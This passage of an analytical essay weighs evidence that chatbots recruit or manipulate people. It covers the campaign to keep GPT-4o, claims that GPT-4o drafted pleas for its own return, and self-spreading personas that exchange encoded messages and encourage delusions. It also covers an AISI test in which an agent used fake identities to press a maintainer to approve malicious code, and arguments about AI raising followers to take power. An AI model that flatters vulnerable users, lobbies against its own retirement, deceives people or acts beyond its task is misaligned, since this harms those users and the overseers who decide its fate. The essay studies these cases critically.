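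Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a small relative of GPT-4o sort them. In 22,879 of them, the user gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes:

| Reason | Share of these posts (up to two reasons each) |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
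| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history | 11% |

Users made a specific demand in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 12% of the demands concerned rights or welfare, a category that covers people as well as AI systems. Users called for lasting preservation or independent use in fewer than 4% of the posts, for example by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publishing the weights would have protected GPT-4o better than anything else, because OpenAI could not then have withdrawn it.

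These figures are provisional. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons against a human reader's on only 200 posts, and has not yet checked the sorting of demands this way. The people behind the 6,270 accounts wrote about ten posts each and may not resemble the many users who said nothing in public.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, treats the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That explanation is too simple for the people who had built their work around GPT-4o. It may also be too simple for those who loved talking to it, because a person can be attached to a model and still be right that its replacement is worse.

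### Did GPT-4o ask people to save it?

In August 2025 an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote about receiving quite a few messages asking for GPT-4o back, many of them "clearly written by 4o". *Bluesky Thread* (2025) preserves a copy of the post. Roon was judging by style and was not a neutral witness. Three months later, roon posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and should die soon.

But suppose the judgement was right and GPT-4o wrote pleas for its own return. People who used it for all their other writing would naturally have used it for this too. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will help with almost any campaign, and GPT-4o might have drafted a letter supporting its retirement just as readily. OpenAI had already used it to write its own eulogy in the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

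We could say GPT-4o asked for help if it brought up its retirement itself or suggested a protest to someone who had not thought of one. Nobody appears to have published conversations that show how often this happened. A coordinated plan is harder to imagine, because ChatGPT answers each user separately and cannot pass information between different users' conversations. But its habit of agreeing with users could still push thousands of them in the same direction.

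Barnes's 2021 essay describes a scenario much like this campaign. A government threatens to regulate companion chatbots, and the companies get the chatbots to win public sympathy by saying they fear being modified or shut down. Kokotajlo, the commenter who tried out such a law on GPT-3, thought users' reactions might produce such pleas without any company arranging them.

Kokotajlo's version fits better, since the 2025 campaign was directed at the company rather than organised by it. But his argument depends on training having rewarded the AI for pleading to survive, and there is no evidence that this happened with GPT-4o. The trait OpenAI says it carried over into the next models was warmth.

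### Characters that users helped to spread

Some people did more than ask for a model back. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez reports searching by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and finding users who believed their chatbot had "awakened" as a character with its own name and personality. Most of these cases began with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, and they became much more common at the start of April 2025. The characters shared unusual interests, above all spirals, recursion and their own awareness.

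The users then worked on the characters' behalf. They posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar character in someone else's chatbot. They made "spores", files that describe one particular character so that people can recreate it later, even on another company's model. Others built websites and forums, campaigned for AI rights, or published the characters' manifestos in the hope that future models would learn from them. Some eventually let the chatbot write nearly everything they posted.

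In one case, two characters exchanged messages in an encoding that their users probably couldn't read. Lopez decoded them and found commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life.

If recreating a character counts as keeping it alive, these users served an AI more directly than the GPT-4o campaigners did. Lopez's evidence for how this came about is much weaker. She had few transcripts, so she mostly saw what people posted afterwards. She gives no count of cases and had no comparison group, so it is hard to assess her impression that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. She also thought the activity declined after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August. This fits her view that an update to the model in late March had set it off, but the evidence in both cases is only timing.

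Who started it is also unclear. In the transcripts Lopez did find, the user had often begun by pasting in a seed. One commenter on her post had set out to study such characters and was soon, by their own account, in an altered mental state that lasted until late June. They had been copying transcripts from one model to another and, because full transcripts took up too much space, asked the AI to condense itself into a shorter text. This "spore" then restored the character on several companies' models. Lopez says that in other cases the chatbot often seemed to suggest the move to another model.

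These texts could spread without anyone planning it. Take an invented example in which 100 people post texts that beg readers to keep a character alive, and another 100 post texts that don't. Each text of the first kind inspires 1.2 similar posts on average, and each of the second kind 0.8. After ten rounds:

100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619 posts with a plea

100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 posts without one

The chatbots would have written both kinds of text equally often at the start, and readers' reactions would have made the pleas far more common. Someone who then searched the internet would find almost nothing but pleas, and might conclude that chatbots are desperate to survive.

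Lopez thinks something like this is the most likely explanation. She compares the characters to natural parasites, which can harm a host without intending to. A commenter objected that the users' behaviour looked more like misguided altruism, because anyone who believed a conscious being was in trouble might post strange texts to help it. Lopez replied that a user's good motives don't make the relationship less parasitic, and that the chatbots had also encouraged people to feel important.

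*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to her post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction is that newer seeds should work better than older ones on the same model, since the more effective texts should have spread further. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and about half produced the right sort of character, but she doesn't report trying ordinary mystical prompts for comparison. If those worked just as well, the seeds would be bringing out something the model was already likely to write.

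### A maintainer who refused

We can't trace any act in the GPT-4o campaign or Lopez's cases to a goal the AI was pursuing, but we can in an incident from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. In one run, an agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

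The agent was Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI reviewed 122 runs with several models and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

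This is targeted persuasion, since the agent was trying to get one particular person to do one particular thing. It also had a purpose beyond the conversation, as Bostrom's AI does when it recruits an accomplice. But AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes the agent as trying to solve the challenge it had been set. It sought the maintainer's help to complete a task that people had given it, and there is no sign that it was seeking freedom or survival. The paper also says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

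The maintainer's position was more like a Gatekeeper's than a lonely user's, because the request was clear and the maintainer had the power to grant or refuse it. We can learn little from one refusal about how often such attempts would succeed.

### Were people recruited?

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace the delusions to unintended drives but don't claim that chatbots plan to recruit anyone. In reply to the objection that these users may have been about to break down anyway, they imagine a man called John, who agrees that it is harmful to flatter someone on the edge of psychosis but does it to his own friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, however fragile his friends were and however many other people he helps. They say the cases provide only "a small amount of evidence" about manipulating healthy people.

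The example of John is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for hidden drives. John keeps his principles when he visits his friends, whereas a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the conversation so far. Gemini saw through Allan Brooks's mathematical theory when he described it afresh. But according to the supplement, Gemini also slipped into encouraging delusions when New York Times reporters tested whether it would.

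Lopez's characters are better evidence for their view. No company wanted its chatbot to write about spirals, and training on approval doesn't explain why so many of them did. Commenters on her post traced some of the themes to internet fiction and to earlier models' writing about themselves, so the training text may explain those themes. Lopez also found a few characters that opposed the cult of the spiral, apparently because their users did, and a strong drive should not give way so easily to the user's opinion.

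*Slightly super persuasion will do* draws a much bolder conclusion from the same cases. It argues that people with AI psychosis act in the interest of AI characters and against their own earlier priorities, and that this proves AI can already "hack" humans. It concludes that a superintelligence would have no trouble raising a following. Since dictators have taken over states with the help of followers, it argues, a superintelligence could back several ambitious people at once and support whoever made progress.

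The cases support only part of this argument. Some of Lopez's users did rearrange their lives around a chatbot's texts. But recruiting someone means getting them to do a particular thing the recruiter needs, and hardly any of these users' work was of that kind. Some characters wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found silly and barely meant to be realistic. According to the essay, some people ruined their lives "for no gain at all" except a delusion of importance. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did receive exact instructions to intercept a truck, but the truck never came.

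The essay also concedes that the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, and it only supposes that smarter models will sway other people. One commenter had imagined talented people uniting around a likeable AI, but noticed that the engineers and security experts such a group would need seemed unusually resistant to falling for chatbots.

Sceptics explain the cases without assuming the model had any aim. They argue that companies trained chatbots to please, and that lonely or unwell people grew attached to the chatbots and defended or promoted them. This explanation fits the GPT-4o campaign well, including the messages in GPT-4o's own style. It can account for most of what Lopez saw, but it explains the spirals only when combined with the influence of the training text. It does not fit the maintainer incident, in which the agent was trying to complete a task and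 had no vulnerable user to please.

Even where the sceptics are right, users can make a model hard to retire whether or not it wants to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to a model as a safety problem in itself, because they may resist its withdrawal whatever the reason. Companies also have a commercial reason to make new models resemble the ones people fought to keep. Over several generations of models, that could favour chatbots that users refuse to give up, even if no chatbot tries to stay in use.

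Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had stumbled on a successful tactic by luck, then became less sure. Either way, she added, future models will have learned that it works. They can certainly learn this from what people have written about the campaign, but that doesn't necessarily give them a reason to use the tactic. It also worked only once. The protests of February 2026 were larger than those of the previous August, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway.
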